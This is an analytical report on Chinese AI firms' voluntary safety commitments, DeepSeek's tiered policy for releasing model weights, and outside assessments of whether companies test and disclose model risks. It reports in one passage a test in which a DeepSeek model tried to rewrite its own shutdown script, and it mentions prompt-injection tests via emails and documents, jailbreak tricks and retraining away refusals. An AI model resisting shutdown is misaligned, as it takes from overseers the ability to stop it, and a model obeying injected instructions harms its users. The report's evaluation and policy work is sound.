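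In 2024, the sixth commitment was mainly a promise to do research. The new version also calls on companies to assess how people might misuse AI in "frontier fields" and to prevent misuse in "high-risk scenarios". Preventing misuse is a stronger commitment than studying it, but the new version defines neither phrase, so it is hard to say what a company would have to prevent.

The commitments don't mention chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, though the drafters could easily have been that specific. Yu Xiaohui, the head of CAICT, warned that people could misuse advanced AI for such weapons at the same afternoon session where he helped present the commitments. Concordia AI considered his remarks significant because CAICT evaluates models and advises on policy.

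The revision also removed the examples of agents and embodied AI, as Concordia AI noticed, and the phrase "uncontrollable elements". That phrase was the closest the 2024 text came to mentioning loss of control. The new heading includes a general promise to prevent safety risks in frontier fields, which a company could read as covering AI that escapes human control. But the only frontier danger the new text specifically describes is misuse by people.

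The seventh commitment, on international cooperation, calls on companies to take part in global discussions on AI safety and share their experience of identifying, assessing and reducing risks. A Chinese company that wants to compare test results with an American one could present the exchange as something Chinese institutions had already encouraged. The rest of the commitment covers public education, skills training and narrowing the gap in access to AI. It does not call on companies to reach an agreement with foreign developers or accept limits on their models.

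The English and Chinese versions also differ slightly. Self-discipline is a foundation for "gaining the trust of the international community" in the English version, where the Chinese has only 社会信任, "the trust of society". The translators evidently expected a different audience for the English version.

### Did any company sign the 2025 version?

AI Frontiers treats the July 2025 version as a second round of commitments and describes DeepSeek as conspicuously absent from it. The article counts this against the Chinese developers but does not list the companies that signed. A reader objected that the second round was just AIIA's plan for future work, so no company had signed it yet.

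The reader is probably right about the signatures, but the 2025 text, like the 2024 text, is a series of promises rather than a list of tasks. The 2025 text calls itself a code of conduct.

The 2025 version changed who makes the promises. The 2024 text ends with a list of the first companies to sign. The opening paragraph of the 2025 text says the members of CnAISDA are launching the commitments, and none of that network's founding members is an AI company. The announcement includes no list of signers. CAICT said it would work with "signing companies" to put the new version into practice, but the phrase could equally refer to companies that had signed the new version or to those that had signed the AIIA Commitments.

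CAICT's January 2026 report supports the second reading. CAICT counts 22 signers for the December 2024 text, and for the 2025 version it reports only that it led the release. The 18 companies that disclosed their safety practices in July 2025 reported on the original six commitments, not on seven. The five newcomers also fit this reading, because although Concordia AI mentions them among the changes in the 2025 version, adding them to the original seventeen gives the 22 companies that CAICT counts as signers of the December 2024 text.

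Probably no company had separately signed the 2025 Commitments Framework, at least until January 2026. If so, DeepSeek's absence from a second round would not be evidence of its attitude to safety, since Alibaba, Tencent and Zhipu had not signed either. CAICT may regard the original signers as bound by the new version, but it has not clearly said so. A foreign company negotiating with DeepSeek could therefore cite the six promises DeepSeek made in December 2024, but could not assume that it had also promised to prevent misuse in high-risk scenarios or to cooperate with developers abroad.

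## Who organised the Chinese commitments, and what follows a signature?

CAICT, the research academy under the industry ministry, drafted the AIIA Commitments, asked the signers how they were carrying them out, and runs voluntary safety tests for companies. So far, signing has brought companies some paperwork and publicity, but no known inspections or penalties. However, binding rules followed an earlier AIIA pledge, so the signers had reason to expect they might follow this one too.

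### From the ministry to the companies

MIIT oversees CAICT, which runs AIIA's secretariat. Yu Xiaohui is CAICT's president and AIIA's secretary general, according to the announcement of CnAISDA's 2025 text. A company that gets a request from its industry alliance is therefore dealing with someone who also runs one of the ministry's research bodies.

A group of institutions led by CAICT launched AIIA in October 2017, rather than companies setting up a trade association for themselves. This account comes from *Chinese AI Alliance Drafts Self-Discipline 'Joint Pledge'* (2019), a translation with commentary from the American think tank New America, which thought the alliance looked "pseudo-official". *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* (Sheehan, 2024) says that several ministries wanted it created. DigiChina (2019), a project that translates Chinese technology policy, identifies MIIT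 as the leader.

AIIA's members include private companies, state-owned companies and universities. In 2019, it had more than 250 ordinary members, more than 125 council members and 29 vice-chairs. Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent, Huawei and 360 were vice-chairs, and all five signed the AIIA Commitments in 2024. ZTE, another vice-chair, had signed by July 2025. These companies probably have some say in what AIIA writes, so the alliance also gives them a way to influence the ministry.

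### Drafting and recruitment

CAICT researched and drafted the commitments and released them through AIIA, according to CAICT's January 2026 report. AIIA's Safety and Security Governance Committee was probably involved. The alliance founded the committee in September 2023, partly to support policy development, and its head, Shi Lin, is a director at CAICT. It is unclear how much the companies changed the draft. In 2019, AIIA gave its members and the public a month to comment on an earlier pledge.

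The organisers in Seoul approached several Chinese companies and got one signature. Seven months later AIIA got seventeen, though it does not appear to have published a list of the companies it invited. Its text did not require anyone to hold back a dangerous model. The easier promises and AIIA's standing in China could each explain the difference, but the number of signatures alone is not enough to tell which mattered more.

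### What the companies disclosed in July 2025

According to Concordia AI, CAICT wanted the signers' reports, due in March 2025, to collect good examples for the rest of the industry. In July, 18 companies disclosed some of their safety practices, which AIIA presented on a public website. There were 22 signers by then, so about four had not taken part. A reader commented on the AI Frontiers article that DeepSeek was among the 18.

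CAICT counts 43 practices in the disclosures, including safety team structures, risk management plans, risk baselines, red-teaming methods and emergency procedures. The average is about 2.4 practices per company, while the text contains six commitments. Unless many practices covered several commitments at once, or CAICT counted only the best examples, most companies must have left some commitments out of their disclosures.

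CAICT's report also describes safety work at several of the signers, although it does not link these examples to the July disclosures. China Mobile issued internal guidance on AI risks in its infrastructure and services. Tencent built a tool that checks 30 kinds of AI software component for weaknesses. The speech company iFlytek audits its training platform's code and has testers try to break into the platform. This security work is useful, but it would not show whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon.

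CAICT does not name anyone who checked the disclosures. Six months after the exercise, it suggested that the industry could in future run tests in closed environments or work with third parties to make sure companies' disclosures are true. Evidently, it did not think that anyone had already verified the 43 practices.

### Tests and standards

CAICT already tests models, but companies enter these tests separately from signing the commitments. It set up a safety benchmark with AIIA and more than 30 other organisations. The benchmark uses over 20 methods of attack, such as hiding malicious instructions in a prompt. In the 2026 round, companies register their models, CAICT tests them in June and July, and it then issues certificates and publishes results, according to *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, an issue of the political scientist Jeff Ding's ChinAI newsletter.

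In July 2025, CAICT published the results of safety tests on 15 models that write code. The models came from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu, which had all signed the commitments. CAICT rated two models high risk, nine medium risk, three low risk and one "controllable".

Ding also points out that CAICT anonymises most of the results in its reports. For example, CAICT reported that one Chinese reasoning model became much more likely to produce harmful content when testers tried to manipulate it, but did not name the model. Anonymised results are of little use to a foreign company trying to find out whether a particular Chinese developer has kept its commitments.

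Standards are another possible next step. CAICT is leading work on an industry standard for managing the risks of AI systems, with requirements for a company's organisation, procedures and risk controls. Commitment I covers many of the same things, so a company that had already set up a safety team and a risk process would find the standard easier to meet. In July 2025, MIIT's standards committee published a guide to the AI safety standards it wanted. The pledge could easily serve as a trial run for both projects, though CAICT does not describe either as a way of turning the pledge into a standard.

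### The pledges of 2019 and the rules that followed

The best-known case of an AIIA pledge coming before binding rules began with an argument over Toutiao, a ByteDance news app that used an algorithm to choose what each reader saw. In December 2016, ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, rejected the suggestion that the app needed an editor-in-chief. The Communist Party's main newspaper, the *People's Daily*, published a rebuttal within weeks. In April 2018, the CAC ordered app stores to block downloads of Toutiao for three weeks. Deepfakes, realistic fake images or sounds made with AI, became a public issue in February 2019, after someone swapped one actress's face for another's in a clip from a television series.

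Early that year, the CAC told AIIA to set up a committee on AI and online content, according to Sheehan. CAICT led it with Zhejiang University and an institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The committee held workshops with academics, think tanks and the big platform companies. It drafted a self-discipline pledge on recommendation algorithms, in which companies promised to protect user data, respect users' right to choose and "spread a positive and healthy online culture".

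The committee also wrote technical requirements for recommendation systems in news and finance. By 2020, AIIA was offering a certification for news systems based on this work. The committee collected examples of deepfake technology and began drafting ways to test software that detects deepfakes.

In late 2019, before the committee had finished, the CAC issued two sets of rules that partly dealt with these problems. One required labels on false audio and video made with deep learning, and the other required platforms to use their algorithms to promote "positive" content. In December 2020, the Party's Central Committee listed recommendation algorithms and deepfakes as subjects for further regulation. The full rules on recommendation algorithms took effect in March 2022, about three years after the CAC went to AIIA. The rules on deepfakes and other AI-generated content followed in January 2023.

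AIIA also published a more general draft in May 2019, the Joint Pledge on Artificial Intelligence Industry Self-Discipline. MIIT backed it and CAICT drafted it, according to an essay published by Nesta, a British innovation foundation. New America's translation has 18 articles on subjects such as fairness, privacy and safety. One article calls for people to be able to take over an AI system promptly, to avoid harm from losing control of it. The 2025 Commitments Framework contains nothing as clear about loss of control.

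The Joint Pledge does not mention recommendation algorithms or deepfakes, and it appears to be separate from the pledge that the CAC's committee drafted. Singer uses the name "Joint Pledge" when he argues that AIIA's work in 2019 and 2020 laid the foundation for the later rules. His argument fits the committee's work much better than it fits the general pledge.

### Did the pledge shape the rules?

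The committee's pledge probably had a modest influence on the rules. Some of its promises reappeared in them. For example, companies had promised to respect users' right to choose, and the 2022 rules let users switch off recommendations altogether. But the CAC was already worried about these technologies when it commissioned the work, and its own December 2019 rules also required platforms to respect users' choices.

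Much of the rest came from elsewhere, as Sheehan shows. The 2022 rules protect workers whose schedules are set by an algorithm, because a magazine article about food-delivery riders had caused a public outcry in September 2020. The antitrust regulator was probably responsible for a ban on using algorithms for monopolistic practices. Scholars had suggested a public registry of algorithms, possibly after studying one in New York. The companies also persuaded regulators to replace the word "deepfakes" with the more neutral "deep synthesis".

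In Sheehan's account, the committee gave the CAC a chance to learn about the technology and try out possible rules. The details were still open and companies took part in the workshops, so the pledge was more than an announcement of decisions the CAC had already made. But the CAC chose the subject and directed the trial.

The AIIA Commitments may not follow the same path. The CAC ordered the committee's work in 2019 and then wrote the rules itself, whereas CAICT organised the 2024 commitments under MIIT, and there is no sign that the CAC had asked for them. In that respect they are more like the general Joint Pledge, which is much harder to connect to any particular law.

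One article of the Joint Pledge called for ethics reviews. Seven years later, in April 2026, MIIT and nine other departments released a pilot guideline on AI ethics reviews, according to *Guideline Released for Trustworthy AI* (Yao, 2026), but there is no known link between the two. The AIIA Commitments therefore seem more likely to become MIIT standards than conditions that the CAC imposes before a model's release, although one earlier case is weak evidence.

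### CnAISDA's part in the 2025 text

The 2025 Commitments Framework bears CnAISDA's name, but CAICT, one of its members, led the work. CnAISDA hosted the session in Shanghai where CAICT presented the text alongside representatives of Tsinghua University, the Shanghai AI Lab and another government-affiliated think tank. A vice mayor of Shanghai gave a speech, as did the head of a centre under the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state's main economic planning agency.

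CnAISDA's official backing has become clearer since its launch in Paris. AI Frontiers reported in October 2025 that an NDRC official had publicly confirmed this backing, though the network's exact relationship with the government remained ambiguous. CnAISDA's official address was at Tsinghua, and it had no staff or budget of its own, so it could not check whether companies kept their promises. CAICT said it would follow up with the signers itself, through disclosures and tests.

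AI Frontiers describes CnAISDA as mainly a way for China to take part in international discussions. That helps explain why the new version added a commitment on international cooperation, and why CAICT's announcement mentioned praise from foreign participants. State-backed institutions were presenting Chinese companies' promises to the world and had expanded them, but there is no clear sign that the companies signed again.

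The 2019 Joint Pledge made AIIA responsible for revising and interpreting the text. If CAICT assumes the same applies to the AIIA Commitments, it can change what the companies have promised. This would be a serious problem for a foreign company that relied on the original wording.

### Does a state organiser make it the state's promise?

Governments elsewhere also organise voluntary promises on AI. The British and South Korean governments convened the Seoul Commitments. In 2023, the US government obtained promises from seven AI companies and then from eight more. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) called them a "bridge to government action". Its *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) said the companies intended to keep the promises until regulations on substantially the same issues took effect.

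The European Union has a similar arrangement. More than 230 organisations had made voluntary pledges to prepare for its AI Act ahead of the legal deadlines, according to the European Commission's *AI Pact marks one year of progress on trustworthy AI in Europe* (2025). A pledge can therefore be a company's own commitment even when a government organises it to prepare for a law.

The Chinese organiser has much more power over the signers than the organisers in Seoul had. Of the first sixteen companies to sign the Seoul Commitments, only Naver and Samsung were based in an organiser's country. The British government could not have done much to Zhipu if Zhipu had refused to sign. All the signers of the AIIA Commitments are Chinese companies in an industry that MIIT oversees. The American promises of 2023 are a closer comparison, because the White House was dealing mostly with American companies.

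CAICT's certificates also help companies sell products to government buyers, and its committees give them an early idea of future rules. A company that stayed away could lose some of these advantages without being formally punished. Managers may also remember that a different agency, the CAC, blocked Toutiao almost four years before the rules on recommendation algorithms took effect. The block showed that a company could be punished for ignoring official wishes before they became detailed rules.

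So far, though, there is little evidence that declining to sign the AIIA Commitments harms a company. Moonshot was not among the signers in January 2026 and has continued to release models since. The signers that did not take part in the July 2025 disclosures do not seem to have suffered either. But Moonshot may never have been invited to sign, in which case its experience is not evidence about the effects of refusing.

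The pressure to sign probably also varies between companies. China Mobile is state-owned, and its managers would be very unlikely to turn down a request from the ministry. A private start-up might sign mainly because the promises are easy to make and good relations with officials are useful. The best test of this pressure would be a company that openly refused AIIA's invitation, but no such case has come to light.

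## How do the companies' own safety frameworks work?

In its risk policy of 3 December 2026, DeepSeek promises not to release a model if it judges the remaining risk unacceptable. The AIIA Commitments contain no such promise. Before publishing a model's weights, DeepSeek compares the model in four areas of risk with the strongest models already available. If the model matches the best in the world in any of these areas, the strictest conditions apply. Tencent, Moonshot, Zhipu and Alibaba also took precautions in the second half of 2026, mostly for individual models.

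### What DeepSeek published

The document is a 12-page summary of a policy that DeepSeek uses internally. The company posted it on its website on the evening of 3 December, and it was gone the next day, according to *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026), a report by the Shanghai news site 观察者网. By then users had saved copies and Chinese reporters had described the contents in detail. The report gives no reason for the removal. DeepSeek may only have wanted to correct something, but a foreign company could not safely treat the text as a standing promise unless DeepSeek reposted it.

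The policy covers four kinds of harm. DeepSeek asks whether a model could carry out large-scale cyberattacks, and whether it makes any step easier in the use of chemical or biological weapons, from designing a weapon to obtaining and using it. Harmful manipulation means persuading or deceiving large numbers of people, or swaying someone who makes very important decisions.

DeepSeek is unusually specific about the fourth, loss of control. *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛”* (赵, 2026) reports that the behaviours the company counts include a model copying or improving itself, deceiving people, resisting changes to its goals, seeking power and building other AI models on its own. The 2025 Commitments Framework has nothing comparable.

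In each area, testers assess what the model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the available safeguards reduce the risk to an acceptable level. Liu gives the example that a model may be able to deceive people without being inclined to. This distinction between ability and tendency is most useful for loss of control, where the danger comes from the model's own behaviour. It is less useful for weapons, because a criminal who has the weights can try to retrain a model that refuses to help.

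### Separate approval for weights and hosted services

DeepSeek offers its models as a hosted service and also publishes their weights, mostly under the MIT licence, which lets people use and change them almost freely. It has to approve each kind of release separately, so a model that is safe enough for the website does not automatically qualify for download, as the trade site ChinaTechNews explains in *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026).

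The approvals are separate because the filters on DeepSeek's own servers do not come with the weights. In a test by Concordia AI, a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 40 percent of the time without such filters and 12 percent of the time with them.

DeepSeek therefore plans to turn off its server-side safeguards when testing every model it wants to release openly. The tested model would then be much closer to what a downloader would get than the version on the company's website. A tougher test would also involve retraining the model to stop refusing dangerous requests, since anyone with the weights can try that.

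Some safeguards can still work after a model is downloaded. *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (程, 2026) describes how DeepSeek filters its training data and trains its models to behave safely. The company also promises licence and usage terms that cover the four kinds of harm, and says it will watch for public reports of problems after release. Of these measures, only the training is likely to hinder a determined criminal, who can ignore the usage terms.

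### The three tiers

DeepSeek sorts each model into a tier by comparing it with models that anyone can download and with the leading closed models available through an API.

| Tier | How the model compares in a given area of risk | What DeepSeek requires before it publishes the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | The usual safety assessment |
| L2 | Equal to or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading closed models | An analysis against red lines, strict safeguards, tests without server-side filters, and the ethics committee's approval |
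| L3 | Equal to or above the leading closed models | A red-line analysis that shows a sufficient safety margin, an internal record of that margin, and the committee's approval |

DeepSeek's framework gives a model a separate tier in each area, regardless of its overall ranking, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026). This is sensible because a general ranking can hide a dangerous skill, as AISI's cyber tests of Kimi K3.1 Pro showed.

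L2 models also need a red-line analysis, but L3 is the only level at which DeepSeek explicitly rules out publishing weights without a safety margin. At L2, more depends on the committee's judgement.

DeepSeek's ethics committee has at least seven members, including a chair and two vice-chairs, drawn from management and the safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. The committee oversees the policy, considers major revisions and receives reports on risk assessments and serious incidents, according to 观察者网. DeepSeek also separates the teams that test models from the teams that manage releases, ChinaTechNews reports. This should make it harder for someone facing a launch deadline to influence a test result.

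The committee is still part of the company, and some of its members work on the products whose release it may have to block. On paper, the company also makes its own decisions about its weights without asking a state official, which matters for whether it could be an independent counterpart. But the idea of a committee may have come partly from the state, since MIIT and nine other departments had issued their pilot guideline on AI ethics reviews eight months earlier.

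### Three invented models

Suppose DeepSeek measures skill at cyberattacks on a scale from 0 to 100. The strongest open-weight model scores 60, and the leading closed model scores 80. DeepSeek has concluded that a model would cross its red line at 75, though the real red lines are not scores. In this example, DeepSeek has just finished three models, A, B and C, all well below the strongest open-weight models in the other three areas.

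Model A scores 55, so it is in L1. DeepSeek runs its usual assessment, including tests without the server-side filters, and finds no unacceptable risk. It approves the hosted service and publishes the weights, with no committee vote required.

Model B scores 65 and is in L2. Without filters, it can break into a badly protected office network but fails against a well-defended one. Analysts conclude that it is some way below the red line. DeepSeek trains the model to refuse more attack requests, and the committee approves releasing the weights to security researchers first and to everyone else a month later.

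Model C scores 82, which puts it in L3. In the hosted service, filters stop nearly all of the testers' attacks, so DeepSeek approves that version. Without the filters, the model is above the red line and has no safety margin, so DeepSeek does not release the weights. The model's low scores in the other three areas don't change this decision, because anyone who downloads the weights gets all of its abilities.

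DeepSeek's options then include pausing the release, choosing a different version of the model or removing the dangerous capability, according to 魏 (2026) in *DeepSeek发布AI系统性风险管理政策 明确高风险模型开源红线*. If further training cut model C's score to 65 without creating new problems, DeepSeek could put the new version through the L2 procedure.

All these decisions concern releases. The policy also includes tests during training, but if the results are worse than expected, DeepSeek looks for the cause and adjusts the training data or methods. The Seoul Commitments go further and can also require a company to stop development.

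### The tiers move with the competition

The tiers' main weakness is that they depend on what other companies have released. If a rival published the weights of a model that scores 85 six months later, Model C would still score 82, but it would be weaker than the strongest open-weight model and would therefore belong in L1. DeepSeek could then publish Model C after the usual assessment, even though it would be no less dangerous than before.

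The real tiers could move about this fast. If the four-to-seven-month gap AISI estimated for cyber tasks holds, open-weight models will match the closed models of December 2026 by mid-2027. A model that DeepSeek had to hold back under L3 could soon fall into L1. If other developers adopted the same policy, each could loosen the rules for the rest by releasing a stronger model.

A slowdown would have the opposite effect. If American companies stopped releasing stronger models, the boundary of L3 would stay where it was and DeepSeek's next models would reach it sooner. Models that American companies built but used only internally would not raise the boundary, because DeepSeek compares its models only with those that outsiders can use. If DeepSeek followed the policy, it would therefore give some reassurance to an American company considering a pause. DeepSeek could still catch up and sell access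 to a hosted model, but it would need to show a safety margin before releasing the weights.

DeepSeek can reply that a release should be judged by how much risk it adds. If criminals can already download a model that scores 85, model C gives them little they don't already have. Withholding it would deprive researchers of a useful model and protect very few people. Open weights also help defenders, who can run a model on their own systems without sending confidential data to another company. 程 notes that DeepSeek therefore records the marginal contribution of each release, meaning the risk it adds to what already exists.

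That argument is good for a single release but less convincing for a long series of them. If each developer publishes a model only slightly more dangerous than the last, no single release adds much risk, yet the total increase after a few years could be enormous. DeepSeek evidently saw this problem, since it also records the cumulative contribution to risk. But it would need to set a limit on that contribution for the record to prevent anything.

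The argument also holds only if the stronger model is a good substitute for the weaker one. Criminals may prefer a slightly weaker model if it runs on a cheap computer, so releasing it could add more risk than a comparison of scores suggests.

### Red lines from Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Lab

The red-line analysis deals better with the problem of moving tiers, because a limit on danger does not have to rise when a rival releases a model. DeepSeek modelled this part of its policy on version 2.0 of the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, which Concordia AI and the state-backed Shanghai AI Lab published together. DeepSeek uses five kinds of red line across its four areas of risk.

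It also defines them as the framework does. According to 观察者网, analysts look at the environment in which people use the model, the source of the threat, and the capabilities that make the harm possible.

For example, in an attack on a power grid, the threat might come from a criminal gang that wants to cause a blackout but lacks the skill. The capability would be the model's ability to find and exploit unknown flaws in the software that controls power stations. The environment would be the gang's own computers, where the model has internet access and no filters. Together these might cross a red line. If the gang could use the same model only through DeepSeek's website, where the company can block requests and close accounts, the risk might stay below that line.

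Researchers at the Shanghai lab have also used the framework to assess the risks of existing advanced models (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*), so the method does not depend on a developer judging its own products.

A shared framework could make Chinese companies' thresholds easier to compare, as Yi Zeng had called for at the time of the Seoul summit. If several developers used the same red lines, a foreign company could negotiate over one list instead of studying a different policy for each. The company would still need to know how close each model came to those lines.

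According to ChinaTechNews, DeepSeek relies on expert judgement instead of fixed numerical limits and does not promise to publish its full analysis of safety margins. Two competent experts could therefore look at the same tests and disagree about whether a margin was sufficient, and outsiders might never learn of the disagreement.

Outsiders should learn something from the model card that DeepSeek promises to publish with each general-purpose model. 程 reports that DeepSeek will use the card to confirm that it assessed the model under the policy, list the areas of risk, summarise the test results, including any outside tests, and give its reasons for the release. If the card for an L3 model described the tests and explained why the margin was large enough, other experts could challenge the reasoning, but a bare statement that the margin was sufficient would be almost useless to them.

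The red lines also leave a gap at the bottom of the scale, because DeepSeek requires a red-line analysis only for L2 and L3. In the invented example, the rival's release moved model C into L1 even though C's score of 82 was above the red line of 75. DeepSeek would presumably still have its earlier analysis of that model, but a new model with the same score could go through the L1 procedure without anyone comparing it with the red line. The usual assessment might still catch the danger, and DeepSeek promises not to release any model with unacceptable risk. A simple fix would be to require a red-line analysis for every model above a fixed level of capability, whatever rivals had released.

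### Precautions at four other companies

Tencent published an 81-page system card for its Hy4 model, a report on how the company tested the model and what it found. The card includes independent evaluations of frontier risks, a first for a major Chinese AI company, according to the Bloomberg columnist Thorbecke (2026) in *The AI arms race has a new front*. Results like these are more useful than a general policy to someone deciding whether to trust Hy4, but they do not commit Tencent to withholding a later model that does worse in the same tests.

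Moonshot reduced the cyber capabilities of Kimi K3.1 Pro. This makes particular sense for an open-weight model, because the reduction still applies when people download the model and run it without the company's filters. A capable user might still restore some of the lost skills through further training. The reduction may also have been modest, given how well the model did in AISI's tests, although AISI may have tested a different version from the published one.

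观察者网 reports that Alibaba and Tencent have also announced measures to reduce the cyberattack capabilities of their advanced models. These reductions also make the models less useful to defenders, who need many of the same skills as attackers, as Hugging Face found when it investigated the intrusion into its systems.

Zhipu carried out security reviews and released the weights of GLM-5.3 in stages, after the delay it had announced in August. Under its own policy, DeepSeek should also consider a staged release for L2 models. A staged release helps if early users find problems while the company can still change its plans. Once the full weights are public, Zhipu has no more control over them than if it had published them all at once.

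Alibaba kept the more powerful version of its latest flagship model closed and added new safeguards, Thorbecke writes. Keeping the model closed gives Alibaba more control than any of the measures for open weights. The company still releases some models openly, and TechNode reported that it published the weights of Qwen4-35B-A3B in early December. Alibaba also has a commercial reason to keep its best model closed, since customers then have to pay Alibaba to use it. It has not published a rule linking the decision to test results, so it is hard to tell how much safety had to do with it.

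## Have the companies kept their promises?

Several of the companies have set up safety teams, as they promised. Whether they test every model before release is much harder to establish, because they rarely publish results. In October 2026, the research firm SemiAnalysis reported finding published safety results for only 31 of 857 models from nine Chinese developers. People in the Chinese industry object to being judged by Western standards, but the companies that signed the AIIA Commitments also promised to be open with the public.

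### Testing before release

SemiAnalysis, a Californian technology research firm, reviewed 857 models released between 2021 and 15 September 2026 by Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, StepFun, Tencent and Zhipu. It could match safety test results to only 31 of them, or 3.6 percent, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). Nine models, or 1.1 percent, had results available at or before launch. SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure for 813 models. The remaining 13 presumably had some safety information but no test result for that particular model.

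These figures cover only what the companies published. In Commitment II of the AIIA Commitments, the companies promised to red-team each model before releasing or updating it, but they did not promise to publish the results. A company could have tested all its models privately and still have no results in SemiAnalysis' count. Results published after a launch don't prove a breach either, since the company may have run the tests beforehand.

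The count also starts about four years before the companies signed on 24 December 2024, and the reported totals do not separate models released before and after that date. If half of the 857 models came out after the signing, including all 31 with results, the share with results since then would be about 7 percent. For the share to reach 50 percent, the nine companies could have released only 62 models in almost 21 months, or about seven each. That is hard to believe, because CAICT's July 2025 tests of coding models alone included nine of Alibaba's Qwen models, according to ChinAI, though some of those may have been older. Published results have almost certainly remained the exception since the companies made their promises.

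The total of 857 averages about 95 models per company, so it probably includes many small or specialised versions. A developer that publishes results for its largest model may not do so for a smaller one. If the main worry is severe risk, the largest model matters most, and a count of only the flagship models might look better for the companies. But Commitment II makes no exception for minor versions, which makes some sense because further training can weaken a model's safeguards.

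Moonshot and StepFun had not signed the AIIA Commitments by January 2026, so their silence does not break those commitments. The other seven companies in the count had signed.

The reported figures don't include any Western developers. The best substitute is the Future of Life Institute's 2026 index, which grades companies on how well they assess the risks of their current flagship models. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C+ because they document their tests fairly well. Zhipu, Alibaba and DeepSeek got an F, as did Mistral of France, and xAI got a D-. The leading American companies would probably do much better than the Chinese ones in a count like SemiAnalysis's, but some Western companies might not.

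None of the nine companies in the index, not even the leaders, had run a human uplift trial on its flagship model. This important test measures how much a model improves people's ability to cause harm, by comparing people who have its help with people who don't.

### What the companies tell the public

The 813 models without any safety disclosure are stronger evidence about Commitment V, the promise of transparency, than about the promise to test. But a warning in the terms of service can be enough to meet Commitment V, and it is unclear whether SemiAnalysis would have counted such a warning as a disclosure.

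Developers have done better at keeping the part of Commitment V that requires them to describe what their models can do, which they also have a commercial reason to do. For example, DeepSeek published benchmark scores for its V4 model, and CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, reproduced its score on a set of hard science questions.

Zhipu had reported no results on agent security for GLM-5.2, so CAISI had less to check when it assessed the model. CAISI ran its own tests, in which an attacker used an email, a calendar event or a document to try to make the model do the attacker's task. A business that lets an agent read its email would want to know how often this works. Zhipu has promised in both Seoul and China to describe its models' limitations, and vulnerability to these attacks is a fairly basic limitation.

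Some companies have done better. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers praised Alibaba for disclosing how prone its models are to misaligned behaviour, or acting against what people want. They also found Zhipu more transparent than its Chinese peers. Tencent's system card for Hy4 goes further than either by including results from outside evaluators. DeepSeek's December policy promises a model card with each general-purpose model, so its next major release will show whether it follows the policy.

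Both Chinese and Western AI companies have declined to report on themselves for outside assessments. For Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025), seven companies submitted reports on their own flagship models. Alibaba and DeepSeek did not, and neither did Anthropic, Midjourney, Mistral and xAI, so the Stanford researchers prepared those six reports themselves.

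### Safety teams

The evidence is more favourable on the promise to set up specialised safety teams. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute raised Zhipu's and Alibaba's grades slightly because both have such teams. At Alibaba, one team works on the Qwen models and another handles security for the company. ByteDance has a new safety department, which Concordia AI covered in its newsletter in October 2026. Several signers also described their teams in the July 2025 disclosures.

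A company may have a safety team without giving it the power to delay a launch. The institute found no clear governance structure at Zhipu, Alibaba or DeepSeek, though DeepSeek has since described an ethics committee that must approve some releases.

Employees could help outsiders find out whether a company runs the tests it has promised, but only if they can report problems safely. None of the three Chinese companies had published a whistleblowing policy by June 2026. Of the nine companies in the index, only Anthropic and OpenAI had. Some reviewers thought there was too little to evaluate in the Chinese cases, while others gave weight to the lack of reported retaliation at Zhipu and DeepSeek. But a lack of reports is weak evidence when a company has no known channel for making them.

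### Safeguards for open releases

The signers promised to take "appropriate" safety measures when releasing models openly. CAICT's coding tests, seven months after the signing, suggest that the safeguards were often poor. CAICT rated 11 of the 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu as medium or high risk. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* also reported that most coding models tested by a major state-affiliated think tank, probably CAICT, lacked sufficient safeguards against use in cyberattacks.

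This does not prove that any company broke its promise, because the text sets no minimum standard and some of the models may have come out before the signing. But it would be odd to call a model's safeguards appropriate when the ministry's own research academy had rated that model high risk.

The companies have taken more precautions since then. In the second half of 2026, Moonshot reduced the cyber skills of Kimi K3.1 Pro and Zhipu released GLM-5.3 in stages. Moonshot took this precaution without having made the promise, so the AIIA Commitments were probably not the main reason for the change. The models had also become more capable, which gave every developer a stronger reason for caution.

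An index launched on 1 December 2026 should make it easier to check which safeguards remain after a model is downloaded. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) explains that the firm runs open-weight models on its own machines, without the safety filters a hosted service might add, and tests closed models through the developer's service. Some tests use common tricks for getting around a model's refusals.

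The firm scores each model on how often it refuses harmful requests and how often it answers harmless ones, with more weight on the refusals. Without the second measure, a model that refused everything would rank first. Open-weight models may score lower than closed ones under this method, but the comparison reflects what a criminal could use. A good score would be evidence that a company had taken its promise about open releases seriously. It would not show that the safeguards could survive a determined effort to retrain the model, and the firm plans to use more sophisticated attacks in later versions of the test.

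### The Future of Life Institute's grades

The broadest outside rating comes from the Future of Life Institute, which gathers evidence on 37 indicators in six areas. Seven experts then grade the companies in the areas they know best. The institute averages the grades within each area, then averages the areas to get an overall score, with an A worth 4.0. The table shows the 2026 grades for the three Chinese companies, with the best and worst companies overall for comparison.

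| Area | Zhipu | Alibaba | DeepSeek | Anthropic | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | F | F | F | C+ | F |
| Current harms | C- | C- | D- | B- | F |
| Safety frameworks | D- | D- | F | B- | F |
| Existential safety | F | F | F | D+ | F |
| Governance and accountability | F | D- | F | B | F |
| Information sharing | D | D | D- | B+ | D- |
| Overall, July 2026 | D- (0.88) | D- (0.87) | F (0.47) | C+ (2.66) | F (0.33) |
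| Overall, December 2025 | D | D- | D | C+ | Not graded |

The Chinese companies did best on current harms, a category that includes benchmark performance, privacy and the handling of incidents. Zhipu and Alibaba scored higher there than Meta, which got a D-. The Chinese companies did worst in categories where the grade depends on what a company has written down about its tests, plans and internal rules.

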